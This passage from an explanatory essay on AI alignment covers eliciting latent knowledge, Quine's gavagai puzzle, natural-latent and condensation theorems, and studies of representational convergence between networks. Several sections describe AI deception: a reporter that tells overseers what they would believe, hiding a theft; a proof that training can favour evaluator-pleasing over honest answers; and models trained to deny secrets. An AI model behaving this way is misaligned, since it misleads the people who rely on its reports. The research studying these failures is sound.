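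Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator finds the parts of the predictor's model that correspond to the diamond and converts them into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator looks for the point with the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

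| Situation | In the training data? | Camera shows | Direct translator: diamond in vault? | Human simulator: diamond in vault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Thief takes it in full view | Yes | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Thief takes it behind an obviously fake picture | Yes | Obvious fake | No | No |
| Thief takes it after tampering perfectly with the camera | No | Diamond | No | Yes |

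The two reporters have the same error on the training data, so the data give no reason to expect that training will produce the translator. If people mislabel some cases, as with the papier-mâché tree, the simulator has lower error because it reproduces their mistakes. If the AI then chooses plans based on the simulator's answers, a plan that hides a theft scores as well as one that prevents it.

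Christiano and colleagues want a method that succeeds however the predictor works internally, so they reject any proposal for which they can construct a plausible counterexample. One proposal is to penalise complicated reporters, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning and so seems more complicated than a dictionary from one model to the other. But the simulator's size depends only on the human model, while the dictionary may grow as the predictor becomes larger and stranger, so the simulator could eventually be the simpler of the two.

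Penalising slow reporters has a different problem. Suppose a thief first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the tampering succeeds, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly could stop there and say the diamond is safe.

These counterexamples show only that the methods could fail. Christiano and colleagues find the simplest training method plausible, since translating what the predictor has already learned may be the most natural way to answer questions. They also doubt that an AI will replace the concept of objects with some unfamiliar physics, as in the diamond maximiser example. They worry more about "messy" mismatches, in which part of a model's reasoning doesn't use anything people would recognise as a concept.

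### Progress since 2021

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better proposals. *ELK prize results* records 197 submissions and $274,000 in awards, but ARC had a counterexample to every main type of proposal. One proposal was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly. Imagine a series of thefts in which the thief puts a false picture in front of the camera, twice as fast each time, until it goes up between two frames. What happens to the diamond hardly differs between the last two thefts, so the translator's answers barely change, while the simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". But a predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Inserting "not" changes a sentence only slightly but greatly changes what it describes, so an honest translator's answers could change just as abruptly.

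Christiano's next approach, published in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), avoids having to translate the model. The diamond normally stays visible because the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If researchers could find this explanation in the predictor's computations, they could check whether it also applies to a new case. A fake diamond might look identical on camera, but for a different reason. In 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reported that nobody had turned the idea into a precise conjecture and that it was "mostly on the back burner". ARC now concentrates on explaining why trained networks behave as they do. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes the researchers' work obsolete.

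*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that rewarding correct answers can't guarantee honesty. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, a training method with no preference among equally capable agents may produce one that predicts the evaluator's verdicts instead of reporting its own beliefs. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent will do this. The proof assumes that the AI and the people use the same variables, so the problem arises even without a mismatch between ontologies. The proof doesn't show how likely training is to produce a dishonest agent, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internals or favour honest agents in some other way.

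*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method for training a language model under evaluators of varying quality, then having it answer as it would for an ideal one. ARC considered a similar idea during the prize contest and objected that a model could learn how each grade of evaluator behaves but still behave badly when asked about a grade absent from training.

Experiments have been more encouraging, though on easier problems. Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name Bob appears. According to the summary in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), probes on the middle layers could often still find the correct knowledge. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested anomaly detectors on such models. The detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked for all tasks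 and models.

Cywiński and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as a particular word, while denying that they knew it. An abstract on the website of MATS, a research training programme, reports that reading the models' internals helped an auditor discover such secrets. Writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting it continue worked better. These experiments show that a model can contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. But people could easily put all of the secrets into words, so the experiments don't test whether anyone could translate an ontology very different from ours.

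### Quine and the meaning of internal terms

The choice between the two reporters resembles a puzzle from *Word and Object* (1960), by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist studying an unknown language notices that its speakers say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing twice and asking whether this is the same gavagai as before would not settle the meaning, because the linguist would need to know which expression means "the same", and a different translation of that expression would make a different meaning of "gavagai" fit. Quine concluded that all the possible evidence about how people speak does not determine what their words refer to, and that there is no further fact that would settle it.

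The argument also applies to the internal terms of a model. Suppose we shuffle the states of one of de Blanc's models with a permutation matrix P. Each transition matrix Tˣ becomes PTˣP⁻¹, and the observation matrix A becomes AP⁻¹. Over any series of actions the P's cancel out, so the predictions do not change. The predictions therefore can't determine whether state 3 or some other state represents the middle of the corridor.

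Splitting a state is more troubling. Suppose we replace the state "diamond in the vault" with two, "real diamond" and "perfect fake", which produce the same observations after every action. We couldn't tell from any data which was true, but the diamond's owner would still care.

The problem of the two reporters is easier in one way than Quine's, whose alternatives fit every possible observation. The reporters give different answers about situations that could really happen, and there is a fact about whether the thief took the diamond. Correct labels for those situations would show which reporter is accurate, if anyone could provide such labels.

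But they do so only if the linguist adjusts the translation of the rest of the language to match. Designers who take a single concept out of a model and make it a goal don't make these adjustments, so an ambiguity that never matters in conversation could greatly affect what an optimiser does. If an AI had the goal of maximising the number of gavagais, and gavagais were rabbits, it would breed as many as possible. If they were stages in a rabbit's life, it could do equally well by keeping fewer rabbits alive for longer.

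The usual reply is that we can rely on more than data and predictions. Linguists translate these words as "rabbit" because that is the simplest translation and people everywhere tend to group things that way. Herrnstein and colleagues inferred a similar tendency in their pigeons.

Shared structure also helps identify the right translation between models. De Blanc's map depends only on how states relate to each other, so relabelling them doesn't change it. It also distinguishes the corridor from its mirror image, because the action "move left" has to lead towards the left end in both models. A larger model has many more relationships that a translation must preserve. Similarly, a cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, yet around thirty letters of coded text are usually enough to leave only one key that gives sensible English. Christiano and colleagues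 hope that the right translation of a model would likewise "click into place" once someone found it.

A codebreaker knows that the hidden message is in English, but parts of a model's thinking might have no human counterpart, and those parts may have no sensible interpretation. The theory of natural latents addresses this problem with proofs that, under certain conditions, one learner's concepts must translate into another's.

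Even if a model uses only human concepts, more than one of them may closely match the one we mean. Its concepts of "diamond" and "what people take to be a diamond" would both be simple and would have nearly the same connections to jewellers, engagement rings and high prices, so it would be hard to distinguish them by simplicity or shared structure.

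## When must two learners' concepts match?

If Quine is right, two learners can agree on every prediction and still divide up the world differently. Wentworth thinks the world itself rules out many of these differences. He and David Lorell have proved a related theorem about when one learner's concept must be translatable into another's terms.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that many kinds of learner in the same world arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. It combines three claims:

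- The world has compact summaries. A full description of a turning gear would include the motion of every atom, but its speed and temperature are enough to predict most of its effects on nearby things.
- Different learners find the same summaries. A person and a machine that both had to predict the gear would both keep track of its speed.
- These summaries are the concepts people use.

The world could have compact summaries that only some learners find, and AI systems could all converge on concepts that people lack.

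Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, divide the hypothesis further and point out that it also requires real learners to settle on a small number of distinct concepts. A learner could track the gear's speed and temperature separately, or it could track a weighted mixture of the two. Because the weights can vary smoothly, the possible concepts form a continuous range. If learners don't settle on a few of them, an AI might have a whole range of concepts close to "human welfare", with nothing to mark out the right one.

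The main reason to expect convergence is that most details have little effect on things far away. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is heading, but not how each of its hairs is moving, because noise soon drowns out the hairs' effects. The AI researcher Nate Soares, who had pursued the same idea independently, gives an example from physics. Someone with perfect knowledge and enough computing power could predict the velocity of one particle in a box of gas a long time from now by simulating the whole box. Anyone with much less, including a superintelligence, can do no better than use the average energy of the gas, and no slightly cleverer concept would give a slightly better prediction. The hope is that "tree" and "window" are at least somewhat like energy in this respect.

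In Wentworth's mathematical account, these concepts summarise redundant information, which someone could recover from many different parts of a system. For example, someone could work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, but couldn't work out the velocity of a single atom from a distant patch. Learners might converge on the same concepts even if this account is wrong.

### Mediation and redundancy

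*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two learners, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same world. Both models give the same probability to every combination of values of two observations, X₁ and X₂, but they may explain the observations in completely different ways. Alice's model has a hidden variable A and Bob's has a hidden variable B, either of which could be a large bundle of variables. The paper asks when Alice can be sure that A is a function of B, whatever B is.

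The answer uses two conditions. A hidden variable M *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given M:

P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) · P(X₂ | M).

For example, the early rolls of a die with an unknown bias help predict the later rolls, but only because they reveal the bias. Someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing more about the later rolls from the early ones. Wentworth and Lorell assume that A and B both mediate, since a good model should explain why its observations are correlated.

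A variable R is *redundant* if each observation is enough to determine it:

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is roughly redundant in this sense, because almost any small patch of the frame shows it.

A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can measure the temperature from either of two well-separated regions of the gas. Once we know it, knowing the positions and velocities of the molecules in one region gives almost no further information about those in the other.

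### The theorem and its proof

The central result is that a mediator determines any redundant quantity. Suppose M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant, so R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). For any fixed value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Since both equal R, R is independent of itself, which is possible only if it doesn't vary. R therefore has a single value for each value of M, which makes it a function of M.

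A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains all of its information. It is also the largest redundant variable, since it determines every other one. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same observations, each latent is a function of the other, so they have the same concept under different labels.

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem applies when the two learners make the same predictions and A and B are both mediators. Under these conditions, Alice can guarantee that A is a function of B if and only if A is a natural latent.

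The "if" half is the result above. A is redundant and B mediates, so B determines A.

The "only if" half follows from Bob's freedom to choose his hidden variable. He could choose X₁ itself, which counts as a mediator because X₁ can't vary with X₂ once it is fixed. If Alice's guarantee covers this choice, A must be a function of X₁. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so A must be a function of X₂ as well. A is therefore redundant, and since it also mediates, it is a natural latent.

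In real data the conditions hold only approximately, so the theorem also needs error bounds. Write H(R | M) for the average uncertainty about R, in bits, of someone who knows M, and I(X₁; X₂ | M) for the information that the two observations still share given M. Then

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

The first term on the right measures how far M falls short of mediating, and the other two measure how far R falls short of being redundant. If all three are small, M nearly determines R.

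### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so its mediation error is zero. The first batch's median is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it and the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it. This figure is plausible because the second batch leaves real doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and the doubt is then roughly one bit.

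Wentworth and Lorell use 0.058 for both redundancy errors and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. One of those errors is actually zero, which tightens the bound to 0.058 bits. The true value is about 0.041 bits.

In the example, a mediator determines a redundant variable, but neither is a natural latent in the strict sense. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, of which the median accounts for only about 0.9. If Carol knows only that most flips in the first batch were heads, she will forecast the second batch better after learning that the first had 900 heads and 100 tails. The bias accounts for all of the shared information, but no finite number of flips determines it exactly. Rounding the bias makes it easier to infer but leaves more of the dependence between the batches unexplained.

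*$500 Bounty Problem* therefore uses the term "natural latent" too loosely when it applies it to a similar variable, whether the bias is above or below 50%. That variable is nearly redundant, but conditioning on it leaves most of the dependence in place.

Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a looser condition, which defines a *stochastic* natural latent. Once someone has seen one batch, seeing the other must tell them little more about the variable. The bias does better on this test, although a second batch of equal size always adds about half a bit. Stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, researchers can look for three variables that each mediate between the other two.

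The looser condition gives weaker guarantees of translation. The announcement of the 2025 paper reported a proof that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a strict one with comparable errors also exists. An update withdrew the proof because of a fatal flaw, but *Redux*, a post from August 2026, supplies a new proof. A commenter on the post showed that the result can't be strengthened to require the strict latent to mediate exactly as well as the stochastic one.

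### Tree species from a leaf or from bark

Now let X₁ be a leaf and X₂ a piece of bark from the same tree, in a forest with four equally common species. Identifying the species takes two bits of information. If Alice can always identify it from a leaf, and bark leaves her with an average uncertainty of 0.1 bits, then species is nearly redundant.

Bob might describe trees with very different variables, such as their genomes or a mixture of ancestry, age and soil. As long as his variables fully explain why certain leaves go with certain bark, they determine Alice's species variable to within 0.1 bits.

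The theorem doesn't guarantee the reverse translation. Alice can't recover a genome from the name of a species, for example. But specifying values through a learned concept mainly requires translating from the AI's variables to a human concept such as "oak".

Species may not mediate perfectly. If older oaks have both rougher bark and smaller leaves, a small leaf will suggest rough bark even to someone who knows the tree is an oak. Alice could add age to her concept, but if a single leaf gives only a vague idea of age, the larger concept will no longer be redundant. The best she can do is an approximate natural latent, with some error in either mediation or redundancy.

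The theorem guarantees that Bob's variables contain the information about species, but not that any part of his model represents species separately. Bob could take the leaf itself as his hidden variable and have no concept of species. Alice's species variable would still be a function of his, but only because she can identify the tree by looking at the leaf.

### How far the theorem reaches

Equal predictions are a strong requirement. Alice and Bob may disagree about other things, but they have to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds cover failures of mediation and redundancy, but not differences in prediction. A highly capable AI would probably predict better than people, especially in situations that people misunderstand.

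Alice and Bob also have to divide the data in the same way. Chan and colleagues give the example of two particles that are always either both to the left of a point or both to the right. If X₁ and X₂ are their positions, the side they are on is redundant. But a physicist could also describe the pair by their centre of mass and the distance between them. You can't tell the side from the distance, so the side is no longer redundant, even though only the description of the particles has changed.

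Even with an agreed division, there may be no natural latent. An exact one exists only when some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. For example, the neuron described earlier learned from leafiness and woodiness, which had a correlation of 0.6. If these two cues follow a joint normal distribution, a function of one always equals a function of the other only when both functions are constant. A constant carries no information, so it explains none of the 0.32 bits the cues share.

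Wentworth and Lorell suggest grouping many observations into two large blocks, because a single roll of a die reveals little about its bias but 500 rolls reveal a lot. Many weak cues to whether something is a tree could be grouped the same way, provided each block is enough on its own to settle the question.

A small error also doesn't mean that the translation is safe to optimise. Suppose one in every 1,000 things that look like trees is papier-mâché. Someone who knows only how such an object looks then has an average uncertainty of about 0.011 bits about whether it is real. An AI's variables could therefore determine "real tree" to within 0.011 bits without containing any information that distinguishes real trees from imitations. The bound is an average over the cases the learners expect, but an AI trying to maximise trees might seek out the exceptions.

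Finally, a translation may exist but be hard to find. Chan and colleagues point out that information theory doesn't account for how a system stores information. Some functions scramble data without losing any of it, but nobody can feasibly unscramble the result. A version of "tree" scrambled this way would still satisfy the theorem, but a designer couldn't use it. Trained networks are unlikely to encrypt their concepts, but the theorem doesn't show that those concepts are readable. Wentworth and Lorell themselves say that communicating agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

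The theorem also doesn't show that learners will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that they often will. A system with limited capacity should favour the smallest variable that contains the information it needs for its predictions, and a system that must handle missing or faulty inputs should favour information it can get from several places. This argument gives good reason to expect some convergence, but doesn't prove it.

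The "only if" half also calls for some caution, because it relies on Bob being free to choose strange hidden variables, such as the leaf itself. If real learners are more alike than that, many concepts that aren't natural latents may still translate well, though without a guarantee.

### Earlier criticism and Wentworth's replies

Much of the criticism of Wentworth's programme came before this theorem. His earlier results mostly concerned infinite limits. The telephone theorem, for example, considers information passing along an endless chain of variables. In the limit, the chain either preserves the information perfectly or loses it. Chan and colleagues object that the concepts people care about lie in between. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases information about it long before that information could reach another galaxy.

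Soares ran into the same problem with a related theorem. He asked what it implied about windows, of which there are only finitely many, and found no version that gave a sensible answer for finite cases. He thought Wentworth had good intuitions but was reading far too much into his mathematics. Wentworth later agreed that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations, and said the conversations took place when his opinion of the mathematics was at a peak.

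The 2025 theorem largely fixes this particular fault. It works with two ordinary observations and gives explicit error bounds.

Another of Soares's objections is harder to answer. Wentworth had proved that if a small summary of the data exists, the probabilities take a convenient mathematical form. Soares replied that Wentworth still needed to explain why such a summary would exist, and Wentworth conceded that this was a large gap. The new theorem has a similar weakness, because it describes what follows if a natural latent exists but doesn't show that "tree" or "window" is one. Soares also expects that any definition loose enough to include windows will include a great many other concepts, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals will determine which of them it uses. If he is right, an AI could understand every human concept and still organise its thinking around others.

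Chan and colleagues' broader complaint is that the theorems don't prove the hypothesis. As of 2023, no theorem showed that learners converge, or that natural concepts are compact and distinct from one another. Wentworth had described the existence of compact summaries as basically proven, but his results didn't address their size. There had also been no major experiments, although Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim and had started on the theory to test it.

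Wentworth said that one of his proof sketches was wrong, that he was less confident in his formal definitions than in most of his other claims, and that a result he had hoped to prove was 80% likely to be false. In a later review of the post, Jenner wrote that he and Wentworth hadn't seemed to disagree much when they discussed it, but that Wentworth's writing was still far more optimistic than Jenner was.

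This criticism seems right, and it also applies to the 2025 theorem. The theorem makes progress on translation, but most of the case for the natural abstraction hypothesis must come from observing what learners do in practice.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but people's concepts come in layers. An oak is a tree and a tree is a plant, so facts about an oak belong at several levels. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers such systems of concepts. It starts from the question of how to organise information so that it is easy to use.

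In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the theory using the analogy of an information desk. The clerks keep their information in notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook labelled with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so the clerks should put the equations in a separate notebook labelled with both subjects. Otherwise, a visitor who asks about both will get the same material twice.

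Ordinary compression instead makes the whole description as short as possible, and someone with a simple question may have to unpack all of it.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A fair coin selects a topic, animals or tools. Three words follow, each equally likely to be either of two words on that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Each word contains two bits, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. The table shows how many bits a clerk has to fetch under three filing systems.

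| Filing system | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word on its own | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic filed under all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Filing the topic under all three words keeps the reading needed to answer each question as low as possible. Eisenstat calls this a perfect condensation. He proved that any two nearly perfect systems must approximately correspond, so two people who organise the same data well can translate between their concepts.

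These conditions are closely related to those for natural latents. Gillen and Chiang (2026) explain in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* that in a perfect condensation, each piece of shared information must be recoverable from any one of the observations it is filed under. In Kirchner's example, any one of the three words is enough to identify the topic. Gillen and Chiang also show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result, in which there is one shared notebook and a private one for each observation.

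The more general agreement is also weaker, because it guarantees only that one learner's concept is a function of the other's matching concept together with all of the other's broader concepts. For example, Bob's notebook on oaks might make sense only to someone who has also read his notebook on trees.

Eisenstat's approach can still distinguish between models that predict equally well. Gillen and Chiang describe 36 points that fall into four clusters, which form two groups. A model that generates the points one by one, basing each on all the previous ones, can describe the whole set efficiently. But using it to answer a question about a few of the later points requires all the earlier ones. A model with variables for the clusters and groups does much better on most questions, and a person would choose the same variables.

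The theory is limited because a perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately. One example is two fair coins and a card that records whether they match. Any two of these are independent, so no two have any information in common to put in a shared notebook. But any two determine the third, so three separate notebooks contain three bits when two would be enough.

Demski also points out that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and he finds the rule about fetching every labelled notebook artificial. But the rule is hard to drop, because if clerks could choose what to fetch and storage were unlimited, the best system would store a separate compressed answer to every possible question, with no shared concepts.

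Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. But condensation, as it stands, also picks out a correct set of variables whenever its conditions hold.

In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat asks how often these conditions hold, using a tree as one example. A model of a visual scene might have one variable for the tree's rough shape and others for its branches. To match the tree in one model with the tree in another, we should be able to infer its overall shape without looking closely at any particular branch. This works if the branches are small compared with the tree. If one branch makes up much of the tree, the two levels are no longer separate, and the most we can hope for may be that a few variables in one model jointly determine each variable in the other. Eisenstat suspects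 that many visual scenes won't meet even a more flexible version of his conditions.

Condensation has been tested little on real networks so far. Kirchner used its score to compare ways of extracting features from small language models. On artificial data with seven shared concepts built in, a sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the ideal score. It did worse than principal component analysis when the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared earlier in a prompt, because it split this concept into many yes-or-no features. Kirchner did not test whether two good representations agree on their concepts, but he suggests training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they put the same concepts in the same places.

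## Do trained networks share concepts with people and with each other?

The theorems about natural latents don't show that "tree", or anything else, meets their conditions, so researchers have to measure whether real learners end up with matching concepts. Two networks are hard to compare directly because the 200th number in one model's activations doesn't correspond to the 200th in another's, and one model may have ten times as many numbers. Researchers therefore compare which inputs each model represents as similar. If two models both represent an oak as similar to a beech and unlike a teacup, they match on those three objects, whatever numbers they use.

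### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

Their main measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, each model gives a list of the k other inputs that it represents as most similar. The score is the average share of these lists that two models have in common:

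s = (1/nk) Σᵢ |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)|,

where n is the number of inputs and Nᴬ(i) is model A's list for input i. To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the pictures to one model and the captions to the other.

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks represented images more similarly to each other than weaker models did. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models. This agreement was measured on 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, as the average share of ten nearest neighbours that two models had in common. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, though this is well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

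They expect convergence because few representations work well for many tasks, larger models are better at finding them, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Suppose a model learns to tell which observations occur close together. Under certain conditions, the similarity it assigns to a and b will be, up to a constant,

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

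which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for text, so both models arrive at the same similarities. Colours come fairly close to this ideal. Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the same arrangement of colours from images as from language, and it resembled the way people perceive them.

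Huh and colleagues acknowledge that most things don't have one picture and one description. A belief in free speech, for example, is hard to photograph, and so are many of the concepts that matter for human values. They also point out that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could cause some of the convergence.

### Similar geometry and identical boundaries

To specify a value through a learned concept, designers need the model to draw that concept's boundary where people would. If the goal is "tree", for example, the model has to agree with people about which things are trees. An overall similarity score provides little information about any one concept's boundary.

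Suppose two models agree perfectly about 1,023 images, but one places a papier-mâché tree among oaks and the other places it among stage props. The two models' neighbour lists for the tree image share no entries. The tree also appears on the lists of about ten other images in the first model only, and about ten in the second model only, which changes one entry in ten on each of those lists. The overall score is still about 0.997.

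Two models could have the same distances between all objects and still differ on where a category's boundary lies, because a category is a region of the representation space and those distances don't determine where the region ends. Two models with quite different distances could also sort every object into the same categories.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates the Platonic hypothesis to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an internal state responds to both trees and good imitations, it might represent "tree" and be wrong about the imitations, or it might represent "tree or good imitation" and always be right. The paper argues that similarity measures based on covariance can't distinguish these possibilities, and recommends studying how a system uses its representations in tasks.

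### Re-examinations of the evidence

Several papers from 2026 ask how much of the convergence is real. Some of them use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which takes every pair of inputs into account rather than only the nearest ones. Each model provides a table of the similarities between all pairs, and K̄ is this table after centring, which removes the row and column averages. Then

CKA = ⟨K̄ᴬ, K̄ᴮ⟩ / (‖K̄ᴬ‖ ‖K̄ᴮ‖).

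The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the denominator rescales the total so that identical tables score 1.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows two ways larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. Wider models can spread inputs over more independent directions, which raises the score expected by chance. For two unrelated models given 1,024 inputs, the expected CKA is about 0.1 if each effectively uses 100 independent directions and about 0.2 if each uses 200. Deeper models can also score higher by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and more layers mean more comparisons.

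To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, recalculated the best match many times, and counted only the part of the real score that exceeded what shuffling usually produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on the overall geometry.

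Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think this correction may remove too much. The layer with the highest chance score may not be the one with the best real match, and its chance score can grow faster with model size than the real match does. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared layers chosen in advance, either at mid depth or at the end, larger language models still tended to agree more with vision models. They consider it an open question whether overall geometry converges.

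*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looked for large-scale structure that doesn't depend on exact distances. For each model, the researchers connected all the inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the network with the shortest possible total length of links, and then checked which links two models shared. All 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would predict, and larger models generally shared more. You, Jang and colleagues interpreted this as evidence of convergence at a global scale. But a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of the shared ones, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one.

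The results on distance from You and colleagues are more informative. Their score gave less credit for a shared link if its length differed between the two models. When a 10% difference reduced the credit to about 0.39, the average score fell to 35% of its original value. At a setting ten times stricter, it fell to 5.5% of that value. A stricter standard is bound to lower the scores, but it also weakened the tendency of larger models to agree more.

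Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether the agreement extends to fine detail. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another vehicle only because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 in the small collection to 0.008 in one of 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

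When Koepke and colleagues kept the lists at 1% of the collection as it grew, the overlap between vision and language models remained stable. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute the collapse at least partly to the finer scale of comparison. This is a fair point about the measure, but it doesn't help much with value specification, which has to capture fine differences such as the one between a tree and a good imitation.

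More capable language models may not close the gap with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, recent ones agreed less with vision models than the earlier trend predicted. On tests closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

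Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. One of their results fits this conclusion less well. Using representational similarity analysis, they ranked pairs of images by similarity in each model and correlated the rankings. Across all images, agreement between vision and language models was 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. Within single categories, such as one breed of dog, it was 77–85%. So the models share some fine structure, and part of their disagreement must concern how the categories relate to each other.

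Training can also affect a model's geometry. Shi and colleagues proved that two simple linear networks trained on the same data from different random starting points can end up with different distances, even with more data. A common technique that keeps weights small removes the difference. However, tests on more realistic networks contradicted several of their predictions, so it is unclear how far these results apply beyond simple networks.

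### Translation without paired examples

If two models have similar enough geometry, it should be possible to translate one model's vectors into the other's without matched examples. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text encoders, which turn each passage into one vector. They gave each encoder a different set of a million passages, so no vector had a known counterpart in the other set. They then trained a translator to produce vectors statistically indistinguishable from the second encoder's, to preserve the relations between passages, and to roughly recover each original vector when translating back.

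To test the translator, Jha and colleagues translated a passage's vector and checked whether the closest vector in the second encoder belonged to the same passage. There were 8,192 candidates, or 800 for tweets. The results varied a lot between pairs of encoders:

| Test | Passages matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers from Wikipedia | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–100% |
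| Wikipedia text, to or from an encoder also trained on images | 0–72% |

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) got similar or better results with a much simpler method and 60,000 passages instead of two million. The method groups each encoder's vectors into clusters, then matches clusters across the two encoders by how close each one is to the other clusters in its own encoder. For example, a cluster about cooking might be close to one about nutrition and far from one about tax law in both encoders. The method uses the matched clusters to make a first estimate of a rotation from one space to the other, then refines it.

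These experiments bear on Quine's puzzle because the relations between passages were enough to identify the right translation. They are the best evidence so far that a translation between two models can "click into place", as Christiano and colleagues hoped.

But these encoders already had a lot in common, since all of them had learned from human text and three were built on the same earlier model, BERT. Among those three, at least 99% of the Wikipedia passages could be matched without translating the vectors at all. The poor results on some medical records also show that a translation learned from ordinary text can fail on specialised material.

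Matching passages is also easier than matching boundaries, because the translated vector only has to be closer to the right passage than to thousands of mostly unrelated ones. On the Wikipedia text, the average cosine similarity between the translated and correct vectors ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, which could easily put a borderline tree on the wrong side of a boundary.

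### Odd-one-out judgements

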